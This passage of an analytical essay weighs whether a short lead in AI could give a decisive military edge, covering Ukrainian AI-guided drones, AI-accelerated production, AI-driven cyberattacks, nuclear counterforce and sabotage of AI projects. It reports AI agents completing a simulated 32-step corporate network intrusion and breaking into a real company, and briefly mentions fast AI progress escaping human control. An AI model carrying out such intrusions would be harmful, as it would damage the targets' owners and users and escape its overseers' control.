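If AI shortens the time needed to field new systems by the same proportion in both countries, the slower country saves more time and the gap between them narrows. A lead in AI therefore matters more as AI speeds up everything else. The Pentagon's delays are a strong reason for skepticism only if AI doesn't shorten most of them.

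Fast research could make weapons out of date before troops get them, because engineers have to freeze a design before a factory can make thousands of copies. If research ran at ten times the ordinary rate and production and training took four years, a new weapon would be behind the latest research by 40 years of ordinary progress when troops received it. A might keep waiting for a better version and field nothing, or field a weapon that B could easily beat with a design frozen a year later. This would be less of a problem for weapons that can be improved with new software.

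Outsiders can't verify whether China fields weapons three years faster, because it publishes nothing like GAO's reports. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service about six years after its first flight, while the American F-35 took almost nine. But that comparison leaves out design work before the first flights, and the F-35 had to meet the needs of three American military services and several allies. Repeated corruption purges in China's armed forces since 2023, including among the people who buy weapons, have probably made officers less willing to experiment.

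### What AI has changed in Ukraine

Ukraine offers the best evidence of how quickly AI can reach a battlefield when a country badly needs it. Joshi told ChinaTalk that an average drone pilot hits the target 15 to 20 percent of the time, compared with more than 80 percent with AI guidance. These are still the clearest estimates of the effect of AI guidance, though the higher figure seems to come at least partly from the companies that build the systems. Some of the systems he described take over from the pilot as far as two kilometers from the target, beyond the reach of most local jammers.

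Newer data show much wider use of AI guidance. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) reported in September, citing the Ukrainian government's defense technology program Brave1, that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. Brave1 gave no starting number in the report, so the increase could be from a small base, and the number of hits does not show how often the drones miss.

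Brave1 and the defense ministry also tested guidance modules from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometers, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 meters away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The target was a lightly armored vehicle, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. Each company needed two hits in up to three attempts, and six of the seven passed.

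The tests confirm that several companies have working products, but they are a weak check on Joshi's 80 percent figure. A module that hits only half the time would pass such a test half the time. The tests also didn't take place in combat, where crews hide their vehicles, put up nets and shoot back.

People are still heavily involved in operating AI-guided drones. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a Ukrainian guidance module called the TFL-1 can keep working when jamming cuts its data link, but a human has to choose the target first. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone flying 200 kilometers without an operator might make an error and threaten friendly troops or civilians, and he expects operators to remain involved in the short and medium term. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman says the software matches camera images to stored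 examples and does not understand the situation as an operator would.

In The Insider's *General AI* (2026), Eric Schmidt ranks the changes that Ukraine's war has brought to fighting among the greatest ever. A claim this large is harder to check, and Schmidt has an interest in it because he runs a company that supplies Ukraine with AI-enabled drones. Ukraine also has Delta, a battlefield management system of the kind Joshi calls decision support. Its effect is much harder to measure than a drone's, because nobody knows what a commander would have decided without it.

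Russia and Ukraine have both adopted AI guidance. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that uses an American-designed chip to find targets by itself. An analyst told The Cipher Brief that Russia has also changed the design and use of its long-range Shahed drones dozens of times. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports another Russian adaptation. Researchers attribute the improved accuracy to upgraded satellite navigation, so it isn't an AI result, but it shows how quickly an opponent can recover from a successful defense.

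AI has made some drones several times more effective, but it has not given Russia or Ukraine dominance on the battlefield. The Council on Foreign Relations credits Ukraine's drone innovation with reversing Russia's momentum, though most of that innovation is cheap mass production rather than AI.

Ukraine's speed depended on special circumstances. It was fighting for its existence, its drones used civilian parts, and its soldiers could tell manufacturers within days what had failed. It also relied on Starlink and on Chinese components, which a country at war with China could not buy as easily. Still, its experience suggests that fielding times of ten years or more are partly a choice governments make in peacetime.

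### Faster factories

People who expect AGI to be decisive can reply that AI would speed up production too. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and his Forethought colleague Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest version of this reply and describes three stages.

1. AI directs human workers. It plans factories, trains people and tells them what to do at each moment. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
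2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. With current physical technology and fully automated thinking, they estimate that this system could double in size about once a year.
3. Very small machines build things atom by atom. By comparison with living organisms, some of which reproduce within days, these might eventually double in days or weeks.

The first stage matters most for a lead of a year or two, because it uses people and buildings that already exist. But if production starts low, a tenfold increase may still leave it low. Ten times the Pentagon's order of just under 200,000 attack drones would be less than a third of what Ukraine expected to make in 2026.

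The estimate also holds only if a factory's suppliers grow with it, including mines, power plants and makers of explosives. The American mobilization for the Second World War shows roughly how long this took with human managers. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in April 1941, for an aircraft that was already flying. The plant did not reach its peak of about one bomber an hour until 1944. AI could avoid many of Ford's mistakes, but it would still have to wait for concrete to set and machine tools to arrive.

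Robots that build robots would favor whichever country started first, and also whichever had more factories. China installs about nine times as many robots a year as the United States, a crude measure of their relative capacity. If capacity doubled every year, the United States would grow fourfold with a two-year head start and eightfold with a three-year one. Even after three years, it would be slightly behind China when China's own doubling started.

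Allies would change that result. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together installed about 130,000 robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics, so China installed less than three times as many as the group. An AI lead of about a year and a half would be enough for the allies to catch up if they shared their AI and factories. Their share of shipbuilding matters even more. South Korea and Japan together account for 38 percent of world output, according to Funaiole, although their shipyards are within range of Chinese missiles.

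Davidson and Hadshar's argument is the best reason to doubt that today's fielding times would last. But there would still be a delay, since a yearly doubling is slow compared with a lead of three to seven months. A rival would also have time to notice the buildup, because new factories and power plants are hard to hide from satellites.

### Cyberattack as a substitute

Cyberattacks do not require factories, because once a program works, its owner can copy it at almost no cost and send it across the world in less than a second. If AI could shut down a rival's power grid, ports and military networks, a country might gain a large advantage within months of a breakthrough, before it built any new weapons. The rival's weapons could also be targets, since GAO warns that a cyberattack could stop any system that depends on software from completing its mission.

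Results from 2026 make this more plausible than it was a few years ago. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated networks, where they have to break in, move from one computer to another and reach a goal. In April it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model finished it in three of ten attempts, and later models have done better.

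The institute pointed out that its simulated network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Both omissions could matter a great deal in a long attack. Suppose every step has the same chance of success and the model can't retry. To finish 32 steps 30 percent of the time, it has to succeed at each step about 96 percent of the time. If defenders reduced the success rate at each step to 90 percent, the model would finish all 32 only about 3 percent of the time. In practice, a model can try again, and many copies can try at once, but failed attempts warn the defenders.

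The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 showed that AI agents can break into a real company. Military networks are usually harder to reach, and an attacker who breaks in and wants to damage machinery still has to know exactly how that machinery works.

Stuxnet shows how much work a cyberweapon can take. The worm, which most investigators attribute to the United States and Israel, took years to develop. Although it was software, its developers reportedly tested it on physical centrifuges like Iran's. It destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that people tend to overestimate the ability of "magic cyber weapons" to get a state into any network it wants.

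A hacker secretly turns a system against its owner, and so depends on something the owner designed and can change. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that this dependence forces a trade-off among speed, intensity and control. An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target, so the attack is likely to do less damage or have unintended effects. Doing more damage requires reaching more important systems, which takes longer and increases the risk of discovery.

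His evidence comes from Russian attacks on Ukraine. In December 2015, hackers who had spent more than six months preparing cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers, but engineers restored it within about six hours by operating equipment manually. A more sophisticated attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. In 2017 the NotPetya program did far more damage because it spread by itself. It also spread beyond Ukraine to companies around the world, including some in Russia.

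Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a harder test of cyberattacks. About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, hackers disabled tens of thousands of Viasat satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian military used. The attack was well timed, but the hackers failed to contain it, and it also cut off remote monitoring for thousands of wind turbines in Germany. Ukrainian officials have given different accounts of how much the attack hurt their forces, and Starlink terminals began arriving within days. In April, Ukrainian defenders and foreign companies stopped a cyberattack on an electricity provider. When Russia began a sustained campaign against the power grid that October, it relied on missiles and drones, which did much more damage than its hackers had.

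The most disruptive attack came later, in December 2023. Hackers who had been inside the mobile operator Kyivstar for months cut off service to about 24 million customers, some of them for days, but the Ukrainian front held.

All of these operations depended on human hackers, and AI could loosen the limits Maschmeyer describes. Thousands of copies of an AI could study thousands of targets at the same time, so preparation that once took two years might take weeks. The trade-off would probably remain, because an AI with less time would also gather less information about its target. But an attacker would be able to do more damage at a given speed, and NotPetya suggests that an attacker who doesn't care about control can already do a lot.

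Defenders can use the same models. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a release of its Firefox browser that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. A country with the best AI might keep such discoveries secret and save them for one large attack. But its collection would become less useful as rivals with slightly older models found and fixed some of the same flaws. If rivals fixed 10 percent of the remaining flaws each month, about 53 percent would be left after six months. If an attack needed three particular flaws, the chance that all three were still open would then be only about 15 percent.

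Some systems are patched much later than others, though. A browser can update itself overnight, while the computers that run a power station or a warship may use the same software for 20 years, and their operators cannot easily switch them off for repairs. Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw to attackers, and AI can help them exploit it before everyone has installed the update. Attackers might have the advantage for some months after a breakthrough, and the most important targets might be among the last to become safe. Nuclear command systems are more isolated, but the stakes are much higher.

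Cyberattack therefore seems the most likely way for a short lead in AI to have military effects before any new weapon exists. But the effects of cyberattacks in Ukraine were mostly temporary, and a government that wants more than disruption has to act while the disruption lasts. A country that blacked out its rival for a week could land troops on an island or destroy air defenses in that time, but only with the ships, aircraft and trained crews it already had.

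## Whether a lead could defeat nuclear deterrence

Since Iraq had no nuclear weapons, Russia and North Korea are better guides to what superior power can achieve against a nuclear state. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the United States and South Korea together have a 1,000-fold economic advantage over North Korea. Neither advantage lets the United States dictate terms on the issues Russia and North Korea care about most, because both can respond to pressure by raising the risk of nuclear war.

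A lead in AGI would not overcome nuclear deterrence unless it let the leading side disarm its enemy. Strategists call an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons a counterforce strike. If it leaves the enemy unable to retaliate, they call it a "splendid first strike".

### How nuclear forces survive

Missile submarines hide in the ocean for months at a time. Mobile launchers, large trucks that carry missiles, hide on land and keep moving. Silos can't be hidden, but an attacker needs almost a direct hit to destroy one, and its crew may be able to fire within minutes of a warning. Bombers can disperse to other airfields. Governments also keep duplicate command links underground, in aircraft and in orbit, so that an order to retaliate can get through after an attack.

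Countries combine these methods differently. The United States has submarines, silos and bombers but no road-mobile launchers, because politicians thought the public would not accept nuclear missiles on the highways. Britain relies entirely on submarines. Russia and China have mobile launchers as well as silos and submarines, so an attacker would have to defeat several kinds of protection at once.

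The table gives 2026 estimates from *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a page that Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) keep up to date.

| Country | Deployed warheads | In reserve | Military stockpile | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | 620 |

China has deployed very few of its warheads and keeps nearly all the rest in storage under central control. An attacker who struck by surprise in peacetime might therefore face far fewer ready weapons than China has in total. After a few weeks of tension, many more warheads could be on missiles.

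Russia's reserve includes about 810 strategic warheads, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The New START treaty, which limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. Russian officials said they would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. If that arrangement ended, either country could load more warheads onto the missiles it already has. An attacker would have the same number of launchers to find, but each launcher it missed could do more damage.

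### Accuracy, sensors and cost

The claim that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy doesn't depend on AGI. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that computers had already weakened the two main protections, hardening by making weapons more accurate and concealment by improving remote sensing. By their estimate, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80 percent chance in 2017.

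Two such warheads aimed at the same silo would destroy it 96 percent of the time, if their failures were independent. Against 300 silos, roughly the number in China's new missile fields, such an attack would still leave about 12 intact. In a summary of the argument for a talk at King's College London, Lieber claims that securing an arsenal has become far more difficult, a weaker claim than that it has become impossible.

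Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks AI could add to this trend. In his view, physics permits a disarming strike, and only cost has prevented one. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI let the leading country build interceptors for $100,000 while its rival still paid $1 million per missile, the leading country would have the cost advantage instead. Pimpale expects AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots.

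Pimpale's evidence does not easily support a tenfold cost reduction. He examines the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 percent on administration. Even if AI made all of that work free, the companies would still have to make and launch their products, which accounts for the remaining 31 to 51 percent. To reach a tenfold saving, they would also have to cut those production costs by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale partly answers this by arguing that the parts are expensive mainly because of engineering and testing. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. Large savings therefore seem plausible, but the factor of ten is a guess.

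Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are more skeptical. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, and at greater length in the 80,000 Hours interview, they accept that AI will help an attacker find and hit nuclear weapons. But they expect second-strike forces to survive, because an attacker has to succeed against all of them at once and a defender can respond cheaply. An essay published by the Modern War Institute at West Point similarly describes a contest between hiders and finders in which AI would help both. On this view, any decisive lead may be brief and hard to recognize.

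AI might help a country protect its nuclear arsenal through deception. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks the "fog of war machine" that worries Hendrycks and colleagues could instead preserve deterrence. If AI is very good at creating false targets, a country that wants to destroy an arsenal can't be sure which of the targets it finds are real.

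### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the ocean distorts it. Submarines are getting quieter, and shipping is adding to the background noise. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither crew had detected the other.

AI could combine weak signals from many sensors to look for submarines. These might include underwater microphones, magnetic detectors that respond to a steel hull, and radar satellites that can sometimes pick up a faint wake on the surface. Pimpale proposes a dense constellation of radar satellites, plus other satellites that would use lasers to look for submarines as deep as 200 meters.

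Water absorbs and scatters light, which limits how deep a laser can detect a submarine. In some of the clearest ocean water, blue light loses about 2 percent of its strength per meter. A pulse that went down 200 meters and came back would have about one part in 3,000 of its original strength, even if the submarine reflected all the light that reached it. In murkier water that removes 10 percent per meter, less than a billionth of a billionth would return. Better software can pick a faint signal out of noise, but it can't recover light that never reaches the sensor. Pimpale also says the method needs clear weather, so a submarine could hide under cloud or in murky water.

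A sighting also goes out of date. A submarine moving at five knots could be anywhere within an area of about 2,400 square kilometers three hours after a satellite detects it. Pimpale accepts that satellites would provide only temporary sightings and that the attacker would need underwater drones to follow each submarine. Winter-Levy points out that most such drones can't operate for long or communicate covertly over long distances. The drones would also have to work in waters the rival defends, since Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay fairly close to home.

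The defender can cheaply make its submarines harder to track by playing recordings of them through underwater loudspeakers or sending out drones that imitate them. If each real submarine had ten convincing imitations, the attacker would have to follow 11 times as many objects.

Submarines have been less safe in the past, however. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy sometimes tracked Soviet submarines well, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Navy never came close to being able to destroy both the whole submarine fleet and the rest of the Soviet arsenal, but its advantage shows that a defender can be slow to adapt.

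Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick concluding that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable for at least 20 years. That forecast should reassure people who expect ordinary progress, but if AI made military research ten times faster, the attacker could make 20 years of ordinary progress in two years.

### Tracking mobile launchers

Mobile launchers are probably more exposed than submarines, because satellites can observe the land far better than the deep ocean. A launcher is safe mainly because it can move after it is seen and before a weapon arrives.

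Suppose a launcher can drive at 40 kilometers an hour and the attacker's last sighting will be 30 minutes old when its weapons land. The launcher could then be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometers. If one nuclear warhead destroyed any launcher within three kilometers, the attacker would need about 45 warheads to cover the circle. If faster analysis cut the delay to 15 minutes, the area would shrink by three-quarters and the attacker would need about 11. Real launchers often have to stay near roads, which leaves the attacker less area to cover.

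AI is well suited to reducing this delay. Winter-Levy says the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and that parades in Beijing provide plenty of pictures to train software to recognize Chinese launchers. Better analysis would not require years of construction, as a missile shield would. The rival might also not notice it, and would then have no reason to change how it hides its launchers.

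A defender that did notice could respond without advanced technology. A launcher that drove twice as fast would have four times the area to hide in, which would cancel the attacker's gain from halving the delay. The defender could also cover stretches of road with netting, build tunnels or put decoy trucks on the roads. In a crisis it could attack the satellites, although that would be much more provocative. These measures have drawbacks. For example, trucks carrying nuclear missiles are more likely to crash at higher speeds.

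### Intercepting what survives

Missile defense could help a first strike because it would only have to intercept the weapons that the strike missed, but even that would be extremely difficult. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia or China and the United States, and travels at around 20 times the speed of sound. For most of the flight it is in space, where a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so cheap decoys can be very hard to tell from real warheads.

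An interceptor can avoid the decoys by hitting the missile while its engines are still burning, but a modern solid-fuel missile burns for only about three minutes. The interceptor therefore has to be nearby, and one in low orbit spends most of its time over other parts of the Earth. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, a 2025 American Physical Society study of defenses against North Korean missiles, estimated that countering ten solid-fuel missiles launched in quick succession would take about 16,000 interceptors in orbit. It concluded that a reliable defense even against North Korea was unlikely within 15 years.

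At 1,600 interceptors per missile, stopping the 12 missiles on one Chinese submarine would take about 19,000. Pimpale proposes tens of thousands of interceptors in space. A force of 40,000 could stop about 25 missiles launched at once from one area. This might be useful after a nearly perfect first strike, but it would do little against an intact Russian or Chinese force.

The same ratio changes his argument about cost. If interceptors cost $100,000 each, as he hopes, the leader would spend $160 million on 1,600 of them for every missile the rival added to the salvo. His $1 million figure for a missile is only an illustration, and real intercontinental missiles cost far more. Against a $50 million missile, the leader would break even if building each interceptor and putting it into orbit cost about $31,000.

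AI could reduce the number of interceptors needed, because a faster decision to fire would leave each one more time to reach its target. It might also design lighter interceptors and get better at recognizing decoys. But the software would need reliable data about those decoys, and a rival could stage misleading missile tests. Rivals can also shoot at the interceptors, attack from unexpected directions, or use weapons other than missiles. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that supposedly has a range of thousands of miles. Winter-Levy adds that a missile shield takes years to build and that the countries it threatens can watch the construction.

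### Disrupting command

An attacker might not have to find every weapon if it could stop the order to fire. Lalwani says the US network for nuclear command and communications has more than 150 separate systems, while the Modern War Institute estimates more than 250. The network includes satellites that watch for launches, ground radars, command aircraft and several kinds of radio. Some countries also have command bunkers about 700 meters underground that could survive a direct nuclear hit. AI would not help much against these bunkers, because the difficulty is destroying them rather than finding them.

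Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to threaten a command network, and the hardest to judge, because outsiders don't know what flaws exist. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack a launch-warning system outright but might confuse or delay it. A delay could help if the attacker were ready to destroy submarines, launchers and silos in the minutes gained.

The attacker would risk discovery by rehearsing on the real network, and a test copy would be only as accurate as the attacker's intelligence about the original. A partial success could also be dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) warned that if a country's command systems served both nuclear and conventional forces, it might mistake an attack on them during a conventional war for the start of a nuclear one.

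One of the cheapest countermeasures to an attack on military communications is to write orders in advance. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. Cutting communications would not stop the commander from firing. Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system that passes authority to launch down the chain of command if a nuclear strike cuts off the leadership. Such arrangements make retaliation more certain, but they also increase the risk of a mistaken launch.

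### Two hundred targets

In the earlier example, country A had to destroy five submarines. Suppose an attacker instead has to destroy 200 silos, launchers and submarines, with the same independent chance of success against each.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 200 | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 2 |
| 99.9% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 99.995% | 99% | 0.01 |

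An attacker that wanted to be 99 percent sure of complete success would need to miss no more than about one target in 20,000 on average. No military has shown anything close to that reliability in a complicated operation, let alone one it had never tried before.

Missile defense would improve the attacker's odds. Suppose each surviving target fires one warhead and the attacker's defenses stop 80 percent of them. If the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each target, the chance that no warhead gets through rises from 13 percent to 67 percent. This is the strongest reason to consider the methods together, as Pimpale does. But a surviving target could have more than one warhead. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200.

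The results would probably not be independent, either, and shared failures can make complete success more likely while making the worst outcome much worse. If all 200 attacks rely on the same software, which works perfectly 99 percent of the time and otherwise fails completely, the average number of surviving targets is still two. But the chance of destroying every target rises to 99 percent, with a 1 percent chance that all 200 survive.

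A real attack would risk both kinds of failure. If independent errors left an 82 percent chance of complete success, and there was a separate 10 percent chance that the rival had secretly found a way to protect all its submarines, the overall chance would fall to about 74 percent. Nobody could calculate that 10 percent from past performance. As Lalwani told 80,000 Hours, an attacker would have to be certain it had seen through every countermeasure, and a president who heard that an AI had located all of China's weapons might reasonably doubt it.

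Some strategists think even a vulnerable arsenal can deter an attack, because a small chance of retaliation is enough, according to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by the Japanese defense research institute NIDS. Even if an attack had a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each target, there would still be an 18 percent chance that at least one survived. A leader who attacked when peace was possible would be accepting that risk of losing a city, or many cities if the surviving target were a submarine. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when it alone had nuclear weapons.

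The calculation is different for a leader who believes that a nuclear war is about to start anyway. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, argue that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. They think destroying 90 percent of an enemy's arsenal would be worth a great deal, and that being able to do so would make American threats more believable. Opponents, whose view Winter-Levy says is more common among academics, argue that the remaining 10 percent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would still be devastating.

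In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale counts a strike as successful if the attacker avoids "unacceptable damage", even if some enemy weapons survive. He also argues that more accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. That could make leaders more willing to order an attack, but it would not reduce the damage the attacker would suffer from a surviving enemy missile.

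### Methods nobody has thought of

Someone who thinks superintelligence would be decisive can accept all these difficulties and reply that they apply only to known methods. In 1930 no strategist could have listed the atomic bomb among the ways to destroy a city, because nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938. The United States used the bomb less than seven years later. Superintelligent researchers might develop something equally unexpected much faster.

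This is a good argument against certainty. A review of known methods can't prove that an arsenal is safe, and skeptics who trust countermeasures assume the defender will have time to use them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could change their conclusion, and they say governments should take that possibility seriously even if it seems unlikely.

The argument can't show that such a method exists. Some of the more exotic ideas can already be checked. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that advanced AI might detect neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. It says they come from missile exhaust, but a submarine's nuclear reactor would be a much stronger source. A detector containing 1,000 tons of liquid, about the size of a large physics experiment, would register roughly one neutrino every few days from a submarine reactor ten kilometers away.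 Better data analysis would not increase the number of neutrinos that arrive. An entirely different kind of detector might do better, but no one could judge that claim without knowing how the detector worked.

A single discovery might also be too narrow to defeat deterrence. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb already hidden in a harbor. The attacker would need several breakthroughs at about the same time, or one that affected the whole arsenal, such as Aschenbrenner's idea of deactivating all the warheads remotely.

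James Fearon thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Geist argues that some of the search problems may be too hard for any computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. His caution seems right, because showing that no future intelligence could solve a problem is almost as hard as showing that one could.

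In the most worrying version of the reply, a superintelligence might locate an enemy's nuclear weapons by finding patterns in data that the United States or China has already collected, such as years of satellite images, sonar recordings and intercepted messages. It could do this in secret, without new physics or new equipment. It would probably work better against missiles carried on trucks than against submarines, which may have left no usable trace in those data. Outsiders can't check whether they did, because governments keep the data secret.

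## What rivals would do, and what force could obtain

An advantage is decisive only if the rival can't respond in time and the leader can use the advantage to get the result it wants. A way to locate every enemy missile, for example, would be most valuable before the enemy learned of it. A rival could try to catch up, protect what it has, build more weapons, find allies, sabotage the leader's AI projects, or attack before those projects succeed.

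### Responses short of an attack

Catching up might be quicker than it was with earlier weapons. Schneider suggested on ChinaTalk that following the leader took about three years with the hydrogen bomb but might take three months with an AI model that a rival can distill. A government that expects to copy the leader's AGI has less reason to panic about losing the race. In his CNAS report, Stokes advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China develops it first.

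A rival can also repair its software, disperse its forces and stock up on spare parts. Frelinger and Mueller recommend this kind of hardening for the United States, partly because it is useful whatever course AGI takes. It also threatens nobody, but it protects least against unforeseen weapons, which Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce.

Nuclear states could respond faster by putting more of their existing warheads on missiles and dispersing them. China could probably do much of this in weeks, while building new launchers would take years. More launchers help even if each one is vulnerable. If an attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each target, doubling the number of targets from 200 to 400 would cut its chance of destroying them all from 13 percent to 2 percent. Some responses, such as automating launch decisions, would make accidental war more likely.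 Rendall and colleagues warn that this automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

A rival's allies would add to the forces the leader has to defeat. Katzke and Futerman point out that an advantage is decisive only if it holds against every plausible coalition of armed forces and AI systems. If Russia promised to retaliate for an attack on China, the attacker would face about 5,000 warheads in the two countries' military stockpiles instead of China's 620. Such a promise might not be believable, because Russia would be risking its own cities for China's sake. Other states might join the leader to gain access to its technology, as Amodei hoped they would.

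### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage would be the most important response. Their name for the resulting standoff, "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. It works in four steps:

1. A state makes a bid for superintelligence that would let it dominate its rivals, or that might end with nobody in control of the AI.
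2. Its rivals find out, through spies, satellites or hacking.
3. They disrupt the project, at first with covert cyberattacks. If those fail, they might bomb the data centers.
4. The first state expects all this, so it doesn't make the bid.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM already exists because AI projects are easy to sabotage. They also want governments to make it more stable by saying in advance what they would respond to and by building data centers far from cities.

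The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A state retaliates after an unmistakable nuclear attack, but under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) it has to act before a rival builds superintelligence, on evidence of what a research project might become. Anthropic's faster progress in 2026 could look like the start of a bid for superintelligence or like a company improving its products. If two governments set different thresholds for acting, one may cross the other's without knowing.

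Sabotage might also achieve too little. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that disabling one data center would be unlikely to stop a country's AI work, because other data centers could do the same job. He expects that if one site did become decisive, its owner would lock it down. If an attack destroyed 30 percent of a country's AI chips, the country could replace them in less than four months, provided its stock grew at the recent worldwide rate of about 3.3-fold a year, and a rival seven months behind would still be behind. Bombing the factories that make advanced chips would cause a longer delay, but many of those are in Taiwan, and attacking them could start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

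Another criticism is that MAIM relies on threats of preventive war (war to stop a rival from becoming stronger). *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in a newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, calls MAIM compelling but proposes a strategy of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Under that strategy, governments would try to convince each other that they weren't seeking a monopoly.

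A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* praises the proposal's candor, especially about missile strikes on data centers, but complains that it presents what it advocates as inevitable. Deterrence exists only if governments believe in it, so officials who read that MAIM already operates might start planning the attacks that would make it real.

### The Manhattan Trap

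Katzke and Futerman start from the two assumptions that make a race attractive: that the first state to build superintelligence would get a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, want above all to survive, and know what superintelligence could do. If both are true, they argue, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. The reasons for racing are therefore also reasons to expect a war.

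The attack could be limited, because China could remove the American lead by destroying enough data centers or chip factories, without having to defeat the United States. Its leaders might judge that Washington would not start a nuclear war over the loss. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about the AI race in which the trailing states regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, because players in a game don't risk their own cities.

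If China can steal the American work, the United States loses its lead, but security good enough to prevent theft would give China more reason to attack. Moving the whole project to a few guarded sites would make the work harder to steal but the project easier to destroy in one strike.

They see three ways a state might race without a serious risk of war, and reject each of them.

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do. But the usual reason for racing is that those rivals are racing too.
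- It might hide how far it has got. Katzke and Futerman doubt this, because a rival could watch its electricity use, its construction, its supply chains and its researchers.
- Its rivals might hold off because they expect to win. Then the race would be very close, and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

They dismiss the first of these too quickly. A state might expect its rival to understand later and race in the hope of finishing before then. That would be consistent, though finishing first would be hard after a commission has publicly recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI.

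Besides the risk of war, the very fast progress that Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage requires would make the AI hardest to control. If people did keep control, the few in charge could use the same power against their own country. A coup would be much easier, and victory for the United States might end its democracy.

For these reasons, Katzke and Futerman call the situation a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their numerical example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets nothing. A state then does better by holding back if it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. If racing alone were worth 9, the chance would have to be above 50 percent. If it were worth more than 10, a state would do better by racing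 whatever its rival did.

So the argument depends on leaders believing that victory would be bad for them. A president who expected to keep control of the AI might not believe that.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by Tan (2025), is more pessimistic. It models a race that has already begun, and finds that a larger possible catastrophe does not slow it. Suppose that whichever side deploys first has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, with a loss of D for each side. Otherwise that side gets a prize V and its rival gets nothing. Deploying first is worth 0.9V − 0.1D on average, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −0.1D. Deploying first is therefore better by 0.9V, however large D is.

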